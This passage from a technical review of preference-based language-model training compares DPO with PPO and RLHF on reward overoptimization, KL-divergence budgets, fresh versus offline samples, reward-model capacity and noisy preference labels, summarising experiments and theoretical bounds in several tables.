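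IPO raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones. Tang and colleagues replaced it with plain fine-tuning on the better response of each pair, and the gap between on-policy and offline training remained on every dataset they tested except Chatbot Arena. With fine-tuning, though, training on the shuffled on-policy pairs matched on-policy training, so coverage may explain the gap when the loss doesn't lower the probability of rejected responses.

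**Model size.** With policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, the gap shrank slowly but didn't disappear. Larger policies had higher best win rates, at roughly the same KL divergence.

### Why the restraint weakens away from the reference

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, offer an explanation that fits most of these results. In offline training, the squared-gap penalty in the DPO and IPO losses substitutes for the KL penalty only while the policy is near the reference.

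When the responses come from the reference, the penalty's gradient has two parts. One pulls each response's log-ratio back toward zero. The other lowers the probabilities of the reference's responses, with a strength proportional to the forward KL. The two parts cancel if all those responses have lost the same fraction of their probability. A policy could therefore move half its probability to other responses without the penalty pulling it back.

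Nguyen and colleagues compared the gradients of the penalty and the KL divergence in an example with four possible responses. The gradients pointed in nearly the same direction when β was large, but could point partly in opposite directions when β was very small.

Their remedy multiplies each pair's loss by the product of π/π_ref for its two responses, so that a fixed dataset approximates samples from the current policy. They cap this weight to limit noise. If each response in a pair has lost 5 nats of log-probability relative to the reference, the weight is exp(−10), or about 0.00005, and the pair has almost no further effect.

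Nguyen and colleagues report that the weighting reduces overoptimization, especially at small β. Weighting can't add responses that are missing from the data, so the method may work largely by stopping training on pairs the policy is no longer likely to generate.

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) found a similar contrast on a much narrower task, in which the model must produce output in a fixed format. At low β, DPO often broke the format, while GRPO kept to it. This is weaker evidence about sampling, because GRPO also received a reward of −1 for every format error and DPO did not. The experiment measured format success, not KL divergence.

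### Whether the results conflict

The three main experiments differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | Rafailov and colleagues, 2024 | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | DPO and PPO | DPO, IPO and SLiC | Offline and on-policy IPO |
| Largest policy | GPT-2-large | 6.9 billion parameters | 11 billion parameters |
| Source of labels | Sentiment classifier | People | Gold preference model |
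| Judge | The same classifier | GPT-4 Turbo | The same gold model |
| Prompts for measuring KL | Test set | 256 held-out | 256 from training, fewer for larger models |
| Tuning | Four settings per method | Seven values of β, one learning rate | Up to 18 settings offline, one on-policy |

The KL values aren't comparable across these studies. Sequence-level KL is summed over tokens, so longer responses tend to have more of it. The 2024 sweep allowed responses of up to 512 tokens, while Tang and colleagues trained with a limit of 128. Tang and colleagues also reduced the noise in their estimate by computing the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary at each token, instead of using only the log-ratio of the sampled token.

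The judges also differ in reliability. A win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points with 256 prompts and about 1 point with 2,048. Small differences in win rate between neighbouring values of β in the 2024 sweep are therefore weak evidence of a real effect, although the hump appears across many runs.

That sweep also used human labels but a GPT-4 judge, so some of the decline could reflect differences between GPT-4's preferences and those of the human labelers. In the 2023 work, Rafailov and colleagues had found that GPT-4, with a simple prompt, preferred long and repetitive summaries more than people did. Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by using one model for both labels and judgments, and they still found a rise followed by a decline.

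DPO could beat PPO even though fresh samples are an advantage. The film-review experiment changed the whole algorithm, and PPO's failure to reach the optimum may have outweighed any benefit from sampling. Tang and colleagues changed only the source of the responses, so their experiment is a better test of what offline training loses. But their on-policy method wasn't PPO, so the size of the gap they found doesn't predict how PPO and DPO would compare.

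The evidence on model size is harder to reconcile. Larger models overoptimized less in the 2024 sweep, but Tang and colleagues found that quality peaked at about the same divergence for policies with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. They caution that models of different sizes have different references, which makes their KL divergences hard to compare.

### How large a KL budget the data can support

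All these curves peak somewhere, and a developer would like to know where before training. The September 2026 theory by Aouad and colleagues puts the useful limit on KL divergence at roughly log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Their full bound also depends on p, the probability that a possible response suits a given prompt. With K as the permitted divergence and s as the standard deviation of the true rewards, the expected gain is at most

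s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The term with K comes from the limit on KL divergence. Even with every reward known, a policy can gain at most s · √(2K) within K nats of the reference. The term with M comes from the limited data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and about 2pM of them suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so the learner can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM.

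The limit depends on p, which stands for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. The 92,000 pairs in TL;DR give a limit of 12.1 nats if p = 1 and 7.5 nats if p = 0.01, but real text has no obvious value of p.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve gains of the same order. Their construction compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which roughly halves the logarithm, to 6.1 nats for TL;DR with p = 1. In their theory, the budget beyond which more movement can't help is therefore about twice the budget shown to be useful.

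In this idealized model, the upper limit applies to any method that learns from the comparisons, including DPO. The DPO policies that Song and colleagues trained on TL;DR ended 45 to 69 nats from the reference, far above the limit. They weren't necessarily that far past their best point, because the limit includes only the divergence that ideal selection would need.

To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. They sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy could achieve. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, log M explained 99.0%, √M explained 80.3% and M explained 57.1%. The returns to more data clearly diminish, but the first two forms fit too similarly for this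 test to distinguish them. In tests with the larger proxies, √log M fitted better.

The experiment supports the recommended KL budget less directly. Its fits describe the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurs. Choosing the best of 8,192 responses reaches only about 8 nats, while log M is 12.6 for the largest dataset. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset had two prompts and the largest had 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the greater variety of prompts.

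A developer using DPO would have to enforce such a budget by measuring KL at checkpoints. The checkpoints would have to start early and be frequent, because the loosely constrained runs in the 2024 sweep peaked after about 180 updates.

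## Comparisons with reinforcement learning and the role of fresh samples

Most comparisons of DPO and PPO report benchmark scores instead of a reward-KL frontier, and PPO scores higher in most of them. Unlike DPO, PPO trains on fresh responses, learns from a separate reward model and penalizes the KL divergence it measures, so a higher score doesn't show which of these differences caused it.

### Benchmark results

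*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) begins with a small example much like the earlier ones on coverage. The reference produces responses A and B with probability 0.5 each and never produces C, and the only label prefers A to B. A policy that produces A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time has the lowest possible DPO loss, while the RLHF optimum never produces C.

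They conclude that every policy RLHF can find also minimizes the DPO loss, but that DPO has other solutions that RLHF would never produce. The second claim depends on the reference giving C a probability of exactly zero. Language models give every response some probability. If the reference and the policy π both do so, any π that minimizes the DPO loss is also the RLHF optimum for the reward β · log(π/π_ref), which fits the labels equally well, so the two methods have the same possible solutions. Training can still reach different solutions with each method, and a developer can rule out some of RLHF's solutions by limiting the reward model's scores.

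PPO had a large advantage on language models. The table shows results for Anthropic's dialogue data and two sets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContests. In iterative DPO, the model generates new responses, a reward model or a set of program tests labels them, and DPO trains the model on the labeled responses.

| Task | Model | Before | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
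| Dialogue, score from a separate reward model | Llama 2 7B | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| APPS, introductory problems solved in 5 tries | Code Llama 34B | 38.6% | not run | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition problems solved in 5 tries | Code Llama 34B | 3.9% | not run | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests, problems solved with 10 of 1,000 samples | Code Llama 34B | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

In direct comparisons on dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest tied. On CodeContests, a model trained with DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset wrote meaningless fragments of code after one epoch.

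DPO did especially badly when the starting model had not seen responses like those in the preference data. On SafeRLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and safety, a Llama 2 7B model gave safe answers 41.6% of the time before preference training. PPO raised this to 99.5% and DPO only to 55.4%. Fine-tuning the model on safe responses before DPO improved DPO's result to 71.8%. Iterative DPO reached 99.9%, but PPO's answers were still much more helpful.

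PPO's settings mattered just as much. With batches of 64 and no normalization of its advantage estimates, PPO solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half the starting model's score. Normalization raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a slowly moving reference to 44.4%. Iterative DPO would have looked far better than PPO if only the first version of PPO had been tested.

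In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller difference on general tasks. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, with both methods on the same five preference datasets. Each score is an average over six categories of skill, measured with 11 benchmarks. The starting model scored 56.8.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
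| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic dialogue | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outscored DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. The safety gain comes from Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3; on the other four datasets, PPO's safety score was slightly lower on average. Ivison and colleagues suggest that PPO helped with reasoning because its models more often worked through problems in steps.

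Training a 13-billion-parameter policy on UltraFeedback took about three days with PPO, plus ten hours for the reward model, compared with nine hours with DPO. Generating responses accounted for more than 95% of PPO's training time.

Neither study compares the methods at the same KL divergence. Ivison and colleagues used β = 0.01 for DPO and β = 0.05 for PPO, but β works differently in the two methods, so these values don't show which policy moved further. In their tests of PPO, lowering β raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 is the judge, but lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics. With the smaller of two reward models, it also sharply reduced the overall average. A method can therefore win on one benchmark by moving further from the reference. These studies help a developer choose a training recipe, but they can't show whether PPO produces more improvement for the same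 departure from the reference.

### Fresh responses with the DPO loss

Online DPO keeps the DPO loss and replaces the fixed dataset with responses from the current policy. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* describes the version by Guo and colleagues, called online AI feedback. The policy writes two responses to a prompt, another language model picks the better one, and the policy takes a training step on that pair. The loss can be DPO, IPO or SLiC.

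Fresh pairs change what β does. Take two responses to one prompt, and let Δ* be their true reward difference and Δ their implicit reward difference. If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the DPO update widens the gap between them with an average strength proportional to σ(Δ*) − σ(Δ). When both differences are small, this is close to (Δ* − Δ)/4. Averaged over pairs that the current policy has just produced, the update then moves the parameters in the direction

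(β/2) · ∇[E[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)].

The expression in brackets is the RLHF objective. Online DPO therefore follows the same gradient as RLHF, including its KL penalty, and β is again the penalty's coefficient. With a fixed dataset, the average is over the dataset's responses rather than fresh samples from the model, so the result no longer holds.

The approximation is also less accurate when rewards differ a lot. If Δ* is 6 and Δ is 2, the true strength is 0.12, but the approximation gives 1. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that a suitable choice of samples corrects much of this error. Their sampler mixes ordinary pairs from the policy with pairs that take one response from a policy moved further from the reference and the other from a policy moved back toward it. The remaining error grows with the size of the rewards and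 with how badly the policy fits them. In their experiments with GPT-2-large, RLHF gained a clear advantage over online DPO as they scaled the reward up from 0.4 to 4.

Swamy and colleagues ran a cleaner test of fresh samples, using DPO with the same settings for both offline and online training on the TL;DR summaries. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same preference pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned model. The policy then wrote 25 summaries per post, and they trained it with DPO on the ones that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. GPT-4o preferred the online policy's summaries more often, and the lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points as they varied the amount of preference data.

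Both versions took the same number of training steps, so extra training doesn't explain the lead. An online round also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human labels. Swamy and colleagues checked the result without GPT-4o by scoring policies on how well they fit the preference data, minus a penalty for reverse KL estimated from fresh samples. The online round improved this score too, so the gain outweighed any extra departure from the reference at that penalty strength, though this doesn't show the full trade-off between fit and KL at other strengths.

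Training on less fresh samples can save time but lower performance. Ivison and colleagues tried generating responses to 512 prompts at a time in PPO, instead of 64, and making eight updates before generating more. Training took 12 hours instead of 60, but the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. That drop is nearly as large as PPO's average lead over DPO. Generating four responses per prompt, in batches of 256 prompts, recovered half of it.

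Ivison and colleagues summarize a study by Tajwar and colleagues, which found that sampling from the current policy matters most when the best responses are unlike those the starting model usually gives. The APPS results fit this finding, since PPO more than doubled the number of competition problems solved but improved the introductory score by only about 15%. Correct programs for the competition problems were rare at the start.

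Fresh samples may not be enough, because iterative DPO made the APPS models worse even with almost perfect labels from program tests. However, the experiment did not use only fresh samples. When the model failed to write any correct program for a problem, Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred response, so many pairs on the hardest problems included a program that the model was unlikely to write.

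Methods other than PPO can also use fresh samples well. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, have an AI judge score each new response instead of picking the better of two. They then train the policy by supervised fine-tuning, with weights based on those scores. They report better results than online AI feedback and online RLHF baselines, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo and on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. They also found that the judge's scores agreed with people more often than its direct choices did, so richer labels may account for some of the gain.

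### What the reward model contributes

In the experiment by Swamy and colleagues, the reward model learned from the same human choices as DPO, so its labels on new summaries can't add information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues also prove that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum under exact optimization if the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions. They therefore looked for another reason why the extra stage helps.

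They first tested whether redundant samples make the optimization easier. If so, adding more should help further, but nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate. Next they tested whether reward models benefit from more varied data than policies can use. They replaced the human comparisons, which cover summaries from many models, with pairs written only by the fine-tuned model and labelled by GPT-4o. An online round still improved the offline DPO policy.

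They also argue that better control of how far the model departs from its reference can't fully explain the gap between online and offline methods, since their online and offline runs used the same regularizer. This is weak evidence, because the same formula acts much like a KL penalty on fresh samples but not on fixed pairs. Their stronger argument is that adding a sampled KL penalty to offline DPO, as HyPO does, closes only part of the gap.

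The models did differ in how well they learned to judge summaries. Swamy and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model, which gives one score to a finished summary, with one that sums a policy's log-probabilities over the summary's tokens. The ordinary model was more accurate on held-out pairs, and adding DPO's reference to the token-based score reduced accuracy further. The models ranked in the same order when they were used to choose the best of many new summaries.

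This fits the explanation they favour, that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. A reward model much smaller than the policy also chose summaries about as well as one as large as the policy, which further supports this explanation.

If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, where an online round improved the win rate by only about 1 point. But shortening the summaries also leaves far fewer possible responses, which should reduce DPO's coverage problem, so the result fits either explanation.

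A second test instead changed the reward to ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a particular human-written summary. A judge would need to know that summary to score others, and could then simply copy it. An online round did not improve on offline DPO, but an extra epoch of offline training raised the score slightly, so the policy had not reached a ceiling. This test is more convincing than the two-word test because the summaries were of normal length and came from the policy, as in the GPT-4o experiment where online training kept its advantage.

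A better reward model doesn't necessarily produce a much better policy. Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one. When they used each one to pick the best of 16 responses, the gain over the starting model rose from 5.8 to 10.3 points. When they used each one for PPO training, the average score rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because the policy improved at mathematics.

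### When a model can't represent the answer

Shi and colleagues study the case where preference data is unlimited but the reward model or the policy cannot represent its ideal solution. They judge each method by the RLHF objective under the true reward, so departing from the reference lowers a policy's score.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the optimum? | Result |
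|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO are equally good |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good as DPO, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good as RLHF, and sometimes better |
| No | No, and both have the same limits | RLHF and DPO are equally good, and online DPO can beat both |
| No | No, and one can represent more than the other | Either can win |

The one-parameter policy from Gopalan and colleagues, which DPO made worse, is an example of an overly limited policy. Shi and colleagues prove that fresh samples don't always help with such policies, even when using their special sampler.

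They expect a policy to reach the limits of its capacity before a reward model of the same size does. A reward model only has to score finished responses, while a policy generates one token at a time and has to account for everything the reference might write next. Suppose the reward is 1 for any answer that ends with a question. The reward model can just check the last sentence, but the policy has to estimate, from the first word, how likely each opening is to lead to a question.

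With limited data, the same difference can make DPO learn more slowly. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses, in which only k of d features affect the first token's part of the reward. From n comparisons, a reward model can reach an average squared error of about √(k log d/n), while DPO's error is at least about d/n. Ignoring constants, these are 0.10 and 1 when d and n are both 10,000 and k is 10. But d/n falls faster as n grows, so the comparison favours RLHF only while data are scarce. With the same d and k, DPO's lower bound drops below RLHF's upper bound at about 1.1 million comparisons.

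Experiments with GPT-2-large agreed with the predictions. RLHF did better when Shi and colleagues gave it the true reward and froze half of the policy's layers, and online DPO did better when they weakened the reward model instead. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, ordinary reward models ranked responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce. The first two results are demonstrations more than measurements, since the experimenters chose whether to weaken the policy or the reward model.

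Shi and colleagues also use their theory to argue that DPO beat PPO in the original film-review experiment because the reward model was weak. That can't be the full explanation, because DPO also beat the versions of PPO that received the true reward.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, reach related conclusions for simple models, in which the reward is linear in d_R features and the policy's log-probabilities are linear in d_P features. Apart from a term for the KL penalty itself, and with coverage held constant, the shortfall in true reward is about

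- √(d_R/n) for RLHF;
- d_P/(βn) for DPO.

With 1,000 features for each and β = 0.1, the two shortfalls are equal at 100,000 comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons, RLHF's shortfall is 0.32 and DPO's is 1. With a million, RLHF's is 0.03 and DPO's is 0.01. Nika and colleagues think data are usually scarce for language models, which would favour RLHF, but it is unclear how many features describe a real network.

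If the true reward isn't linear in the features, RLHF has an additional error that no amount of data removes. DPO can shrink its corresponding error if the policy can represent the optimum closely. It does this by lowering β as the dataset grows, which loosens the constraint keeping the policy near the reference model. Nika and colleagues measure true reward without subtracting a KL penalty, so their result doesn't show that DPO achieves a better trade-off between reward and departure from the reference.

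### Whether fresh samples keep the policy close

Reinforcement learning may also keep a policy near its starting point without a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on chemistry questions with four methods that differ in whether they use fresh responses and whether they learn from wrong answers.

| Method | Fresh responses | Learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes |
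| Reinforcement on correct answers only | Yes | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning | No | No |
| SimPO | No | Yes |

Both methods that trained on fresh responses reached a given accuracy with a smaller KL divergence from the starting model. SimPO behaved like supervised fine-tuning, even though it learned from pairs that included wrong answers. Learning from wrong answers therefore made little difference, contrary to an explanation Lai and colleagues proposed for why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

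Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, using ten different wordings with a probability of 1% each. A policy that is always correct and uses all ten wordings equally often has a reverse KL of log 10, or 2.3 nats, from the starting model. A policy that always gives the same one of these correct wordings has a reverse KL of log 100, or 4.6 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones converges to the always-correct policy with the lowest reverse KL. Supervised fine-tuning instead moves the model toward the distribution of its example answers, which may be farther away.

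Fresh sampling is only one way to keep a model close to its reference. In a toy image task, Shenfeld and colleagues identified the correct labels that required the least departure. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between accuracy and forgetting.

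The theorem doesn't apply to preference training, because it relies on many responses being equally good. A reward model gives almost every response a different score. If one of the ten wordings scores slightly above the others, the only policy with the highest expected reward always uses that wording, which puts it 4.6 nats from the reference. For a long answer to an open question, the distance could be far greater.

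The experiment doesn't settle the question for DPO either, because SimPO has no reference model and its wrong answers came from another model. The measurements on human preferences are mixed. Tang and colleagues found that fresh samples gave higher quality at equal divergence, but in the *REBEL* results PPO stayed much closer to the reference than DPO at only one of the two model sizes. So on preference data, fresh samples seem to improve quality for a given departure from the reference, but they don't reliably keep that departure small.

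### How much control reinforcement learning keeps

PPO's KL penalty also controls divergence less exactly than the RLHF objective suggests. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β automatically to reach a target KL, but Ivison and colleagues kept it fixed and note that most recent implementations do the same. With β fixed, the final divergence depends on training, as it does in DPO, and the right β depends on the reward model. Ivison and colleagues used 0.05 with the 13-billion-parameter reward model and 0.0325 with the larger one, which allowed a weaker penalty.

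PPO's success on APPS came partly from updating the reference toward the current policy during training. Xu and colleagues argue that a fixed reference would hold the policy too close to its starting point on hard tasks. When the reference moves, as in TR-DPO, the penalty no longer limits the total distance from the original model.

Sampling also adds errors. Suppose a policy has begun to give a new kind of response 1% of the time. A batch of 64 responses has about a 47% chance of containing one, so the KL estimate from a single batch often misses the change. Over several batches, though, the penalty will reflect it.

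The samples may also come from a slightly different distribution than the policy's. Ivison and colleagues generated training responses at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely. If one token has a probability of 99% and another 1%, this temperature produces the rarer one only 0.14% of the time. Unless the software applies the same temperature when it computes the log-ratios, their average is not the policy's KL divergence and gives too little weight to rare responses. Even correct samples can't help if the gradient is wrong. In the runs where Shah and colleagues differentiated the log-ratio directly, the penalty did not systematically pull the policy toward the reference.

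Some researchers, including Shenfeld and colleagues, do reinforcement learning without the penalty. This is easier to justify when the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, because there is no learned score to exploit and nothing pushes the policy to keep changing once it is always right. With a learned reward model, the penalty still seems to be needed, since Ivison and colleagues saw overall scores drop sharply at low β.

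Without the penalty, PPO still limits the size of each update, but many small updates can add up to a large departure. A developer can still measure the divergence on the run's fresh responses; this takes one extra pass through the original model. If the divergence grows too large, the developer can stop the run or restore the penalty. Online DPO allows the same check.

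## Sensitivity to the quality of preference data

DPO and RLHF learn from the same comparisons, so defects in the data can harm both. The main kinds of defect are wrong labels, responses from an unsuitable source, an unlucky choice of pairs, preferred responses that are themselves poor, and preferences that track something irrelevant, such as length.

Few experiments on these defects measured KL divergence. Those that did found that wrong labels slow the policy's departure from the reference, and that a poor reference makes a larger departure worthwhile. The experiments on the choice of pairs, the quality of preferred responses, and length bias measured only how well the trained policy performs.

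### Wrong labels

Suppose each label reverses the labeler's true preference with probability ε. If labelers prefer A to B with probability p, the labels favour A with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). With a reward difference of 1 and ε = 0.2, that probability falls from 73% to 64%, and β times the log-ratio gap at DPO's optimum falls from 1 to 0.57. This product can't exceed log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 here, however large the true reward difference is. With unlimited labels, random errors therefore leave the ranking intact and keep the policy closer to the reference. Training a reward model on the same labels shrinks its scores in the same way.

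Label errors do more harm in pairs with only one label, which are the majority. Suppose training has pushed β times the gap to 2 in the right direction for every pair. A correctly labelled pair then has a gradient weight of 0.12, and a wrongly labelled pair has 0.88. If one label in ten is wrong, the wrongly labelled pairs supply about 45% of the total weight.

Two corrections use an estimate of ε. Write L for the DPO loss with the label as given and L′ for the loss with the label reversed. Conservative DPO (cDPO) minimizes (1 − ε)L + εL′. Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) introduced in *Provably Robust DPO*, minimizes

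[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε).

The rDPO loss, averaged over the random label errors, equals the DPO loss on clean labels because the terms for the wrong direction cancel. The table shows the result of training with each loss when ε = 0.2.

| Loss | β × gap with unlimited labels, reward difference 1 | β × gap with one label |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 1.00 | grows without limit |
| DPO, noisy labels | 0.57 | grows without limit |
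| cDPO, noisy labels | 0.34 | stops at 1.39 |
| rDPO, noisy labels | 1.00 | grows without limit |

cDPO gives each pair a stopping point but shrinks the gap a second time. rDPO restores the correct gap on average but has weaker control over a pair with only one label. Its weight is DPO's weight plus ε/(1 − 2ε), so at ε = 0.2 it never falls below 0.33, and the loss has no lower limit. Chowdhury and colleagues' guarantee avoids this problem by assuming bounded parameters. It also implies that rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO needs with clean labels, which is 2.8 times at ε = 0.2 and 25 times at ε = 0.4.

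Chowdhury and colleagues tested DPO and PPO on a version of the film-review task from the original DPO experiment, with 40% of the labels reversed at random. The table gives the average true reward at the end of training. The PPO versions apply each correction to the reward model's loss.

| | Clean labels | Noisy labels | Conservative loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
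| PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Noisy labels lowered PPO's score more than DPO's, so a separate reward model gave no protection against random errors. But this result comes from a single easy task, and DPO's score on noisy labels varied between 0.72 and 0.93 during the run.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, measured the departure from the reference on a similar task. As expected from the shrinking gap, reversing 10% or 30% of the labels at β = 0.1 slowed the growth of KL divergence over one epoch and lowered the reward. But when 40% of labels were wrong, lowering β did not restore the lost reward, so the noise must also have changed what the policy learned.

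Dr. DPO gives less weight to pairs that the policy ranks against the label. At its default setting, it multiplies DPO's weight by σ(β · gap), up to a constant. Pairs with β · gap at 2 and at −2 then count equally, whereas DPO gives the second about seven times the weight of the first. On Anthropic's dialogue data with 40% of labels reversed, Dr. DPO won 61.7% of comparisons at a KL divergence of 7.96, against 49.0% for DPO at 8.32, so the gain didn't come from moving further from the reference. The size of the gain is harder to trust, because Dr. DPO won only 56.7% with no added errors, and it is hard to see why worse labels would help.

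In the more recent *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 20,000 pairs of real chat data from UltraFeedback, with several levels of noise. A reward model compared each policy's answers with those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels, so a 50% win rate means equal quality.

| Method | No added errors | 10% | 20% | 30% |
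|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | not run | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | not run | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Luo and colleagues gave cDPO and rDPO the true error rate, which a developer wouldn't know, but cDPO still did worse than DPO. Every method used the same β, and cDPO's smaller gaps may have kept its policy too close to the reference, but nobody can tell without KL measurements.

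The two methods that still performed well adjust each pair separately. RW-DPO gives every pair a reliability between 0 and 1. It uses the label as given at 1, ignores it at 0.5 and reverses it at 0. A penalty keeps the reliability at exactly 1 unless the policy's ranking strongly contradicts the label. PLC-DPO blends each pair's loss with the loss for the reversed label, in proportions that depend on the policy's ranking.

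Both beat DPO even with no added errors, perhaps because the original labels already contain some. *PLC-DPO* (2026) reports that an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of held-out UltraFeedback labels, although some of those disagreements will be the reward model's mistakes.

It is less clear that these methods work by finding the wrong labels. Luo and colleagues calculated that PLC-DPO's correction fell on reversed pairs no more often than it would by chance, yet its win rates matched those of RW-DPO, which did concentrate on reversed pairs. *PLC-DPO* reports better targeting, with an average estimated error probability of 0.47 for reversed pairs and 0.20 for the others. The paper's figures accumulate over training, whereas Luo and colleagues used the final model, which may already have fitted some of the wrong labels.

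A single label gives only limited evidence of whether it is correct. Luo and colleagues prove that, when errors are as likely as correct labels, even the best possible test using the true reward misclassifies a pair with probability 1/(1 + exp(d)), where d is the size of the reward difference. For a difference of 1, that is 27%. Identifying every error among 20,000 pairs would require differences of about log 20,000, or about 10.

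Errors that follow a pattern are harder to repair than random ones. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, random errors left the direction of the learned preference off by 0.38 radians under both DPO and rDPO, and rDPO corrected only the preference's strength. When the errors depended on an irrelevant feature, the direction was off by 0.59 radians under both methods. Results on safety data are also less encouraging than the flat results in the table. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that every method it tested, including its own, got worse as the error rate rose from 0% to 30%.

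### Who wrote the responses

Developers often take preferred responses from a strong model and rejected ones from a weaker model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* derives what DPO converges to in that case. If π_w and π_l are the distributions of preferred and rejected responses, and the two responses in a pair are independent, the optimal policy is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · (π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x))^(1/β).

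DPO therefore treats every difference between the two sources as a preference, including differences in style. Suppose the rejected responces come from the reference, which uses bulleted lists in 10% of its answers, and the preferred responses come from a source that uses them in 50%. If the sources differ in no other way, DPO's optimum depends on β as follows.

| β | Answers with lists | KL from the reference |
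|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 1.76 |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 2.30 |

At β = 1 the policy matches the preferred source, and it overshoots at the smaller values that are commonly used. A reward model with enough capacity would learn the same log-ratio from these pairs, so RLHF has the same optimum. In practice, however, a mismatch between the policy and the preference data seems to hurt DPO more, as in the SafeRLHF comparison by Xu and colleagues.

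Mixing in the policy's own responses (on-policy data) helps more when the rest of the data are good. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* tested this with an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 project. With good preferred responses, making 10% of the data on-policy raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.5% to 39.4%. With poor ones, the win rate rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Raising the on-policy share from 10% to 20% brought no further gain, and with the good responses, accuracy on a truthfulness test fell by about 2 points.

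*What Matters in Data for DPO?* analyzes a form of online DPO in which the preferred responses stay fixed and the current policy generates all the rejected ones. It shows that for small β, the gradient is close to that of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses plus a KL penalty with coefficient β/2. The approximation drops other terms of the same order as the penalty, so it supports the link with fine-tuning more strongly than it supports control over KL. The experiments are consistent with this reading. On UltraFeedback prompts, this form of online DPO had a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for plain fine-tuning on the same preferred responses.

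Bad data can also enter earlier, through the supervised examples used to train the reference. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned one reference on film reviews and another on text from the untuned GPT-2-large, then ran DPO from each on the same preference pairs. The policy with the better reference earned more reward at low KL divergence, and the two policies' rewards converged only beyond about 10 nats. When all the fine-tuning data were poor, a weaker constraint (β = 0.01) worked better than a stronger one (β = 0.1). The same choice would arise in RLHF, since its penalty also pulls the policy toward the poor reference.

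### Which pairs people compare, and how often

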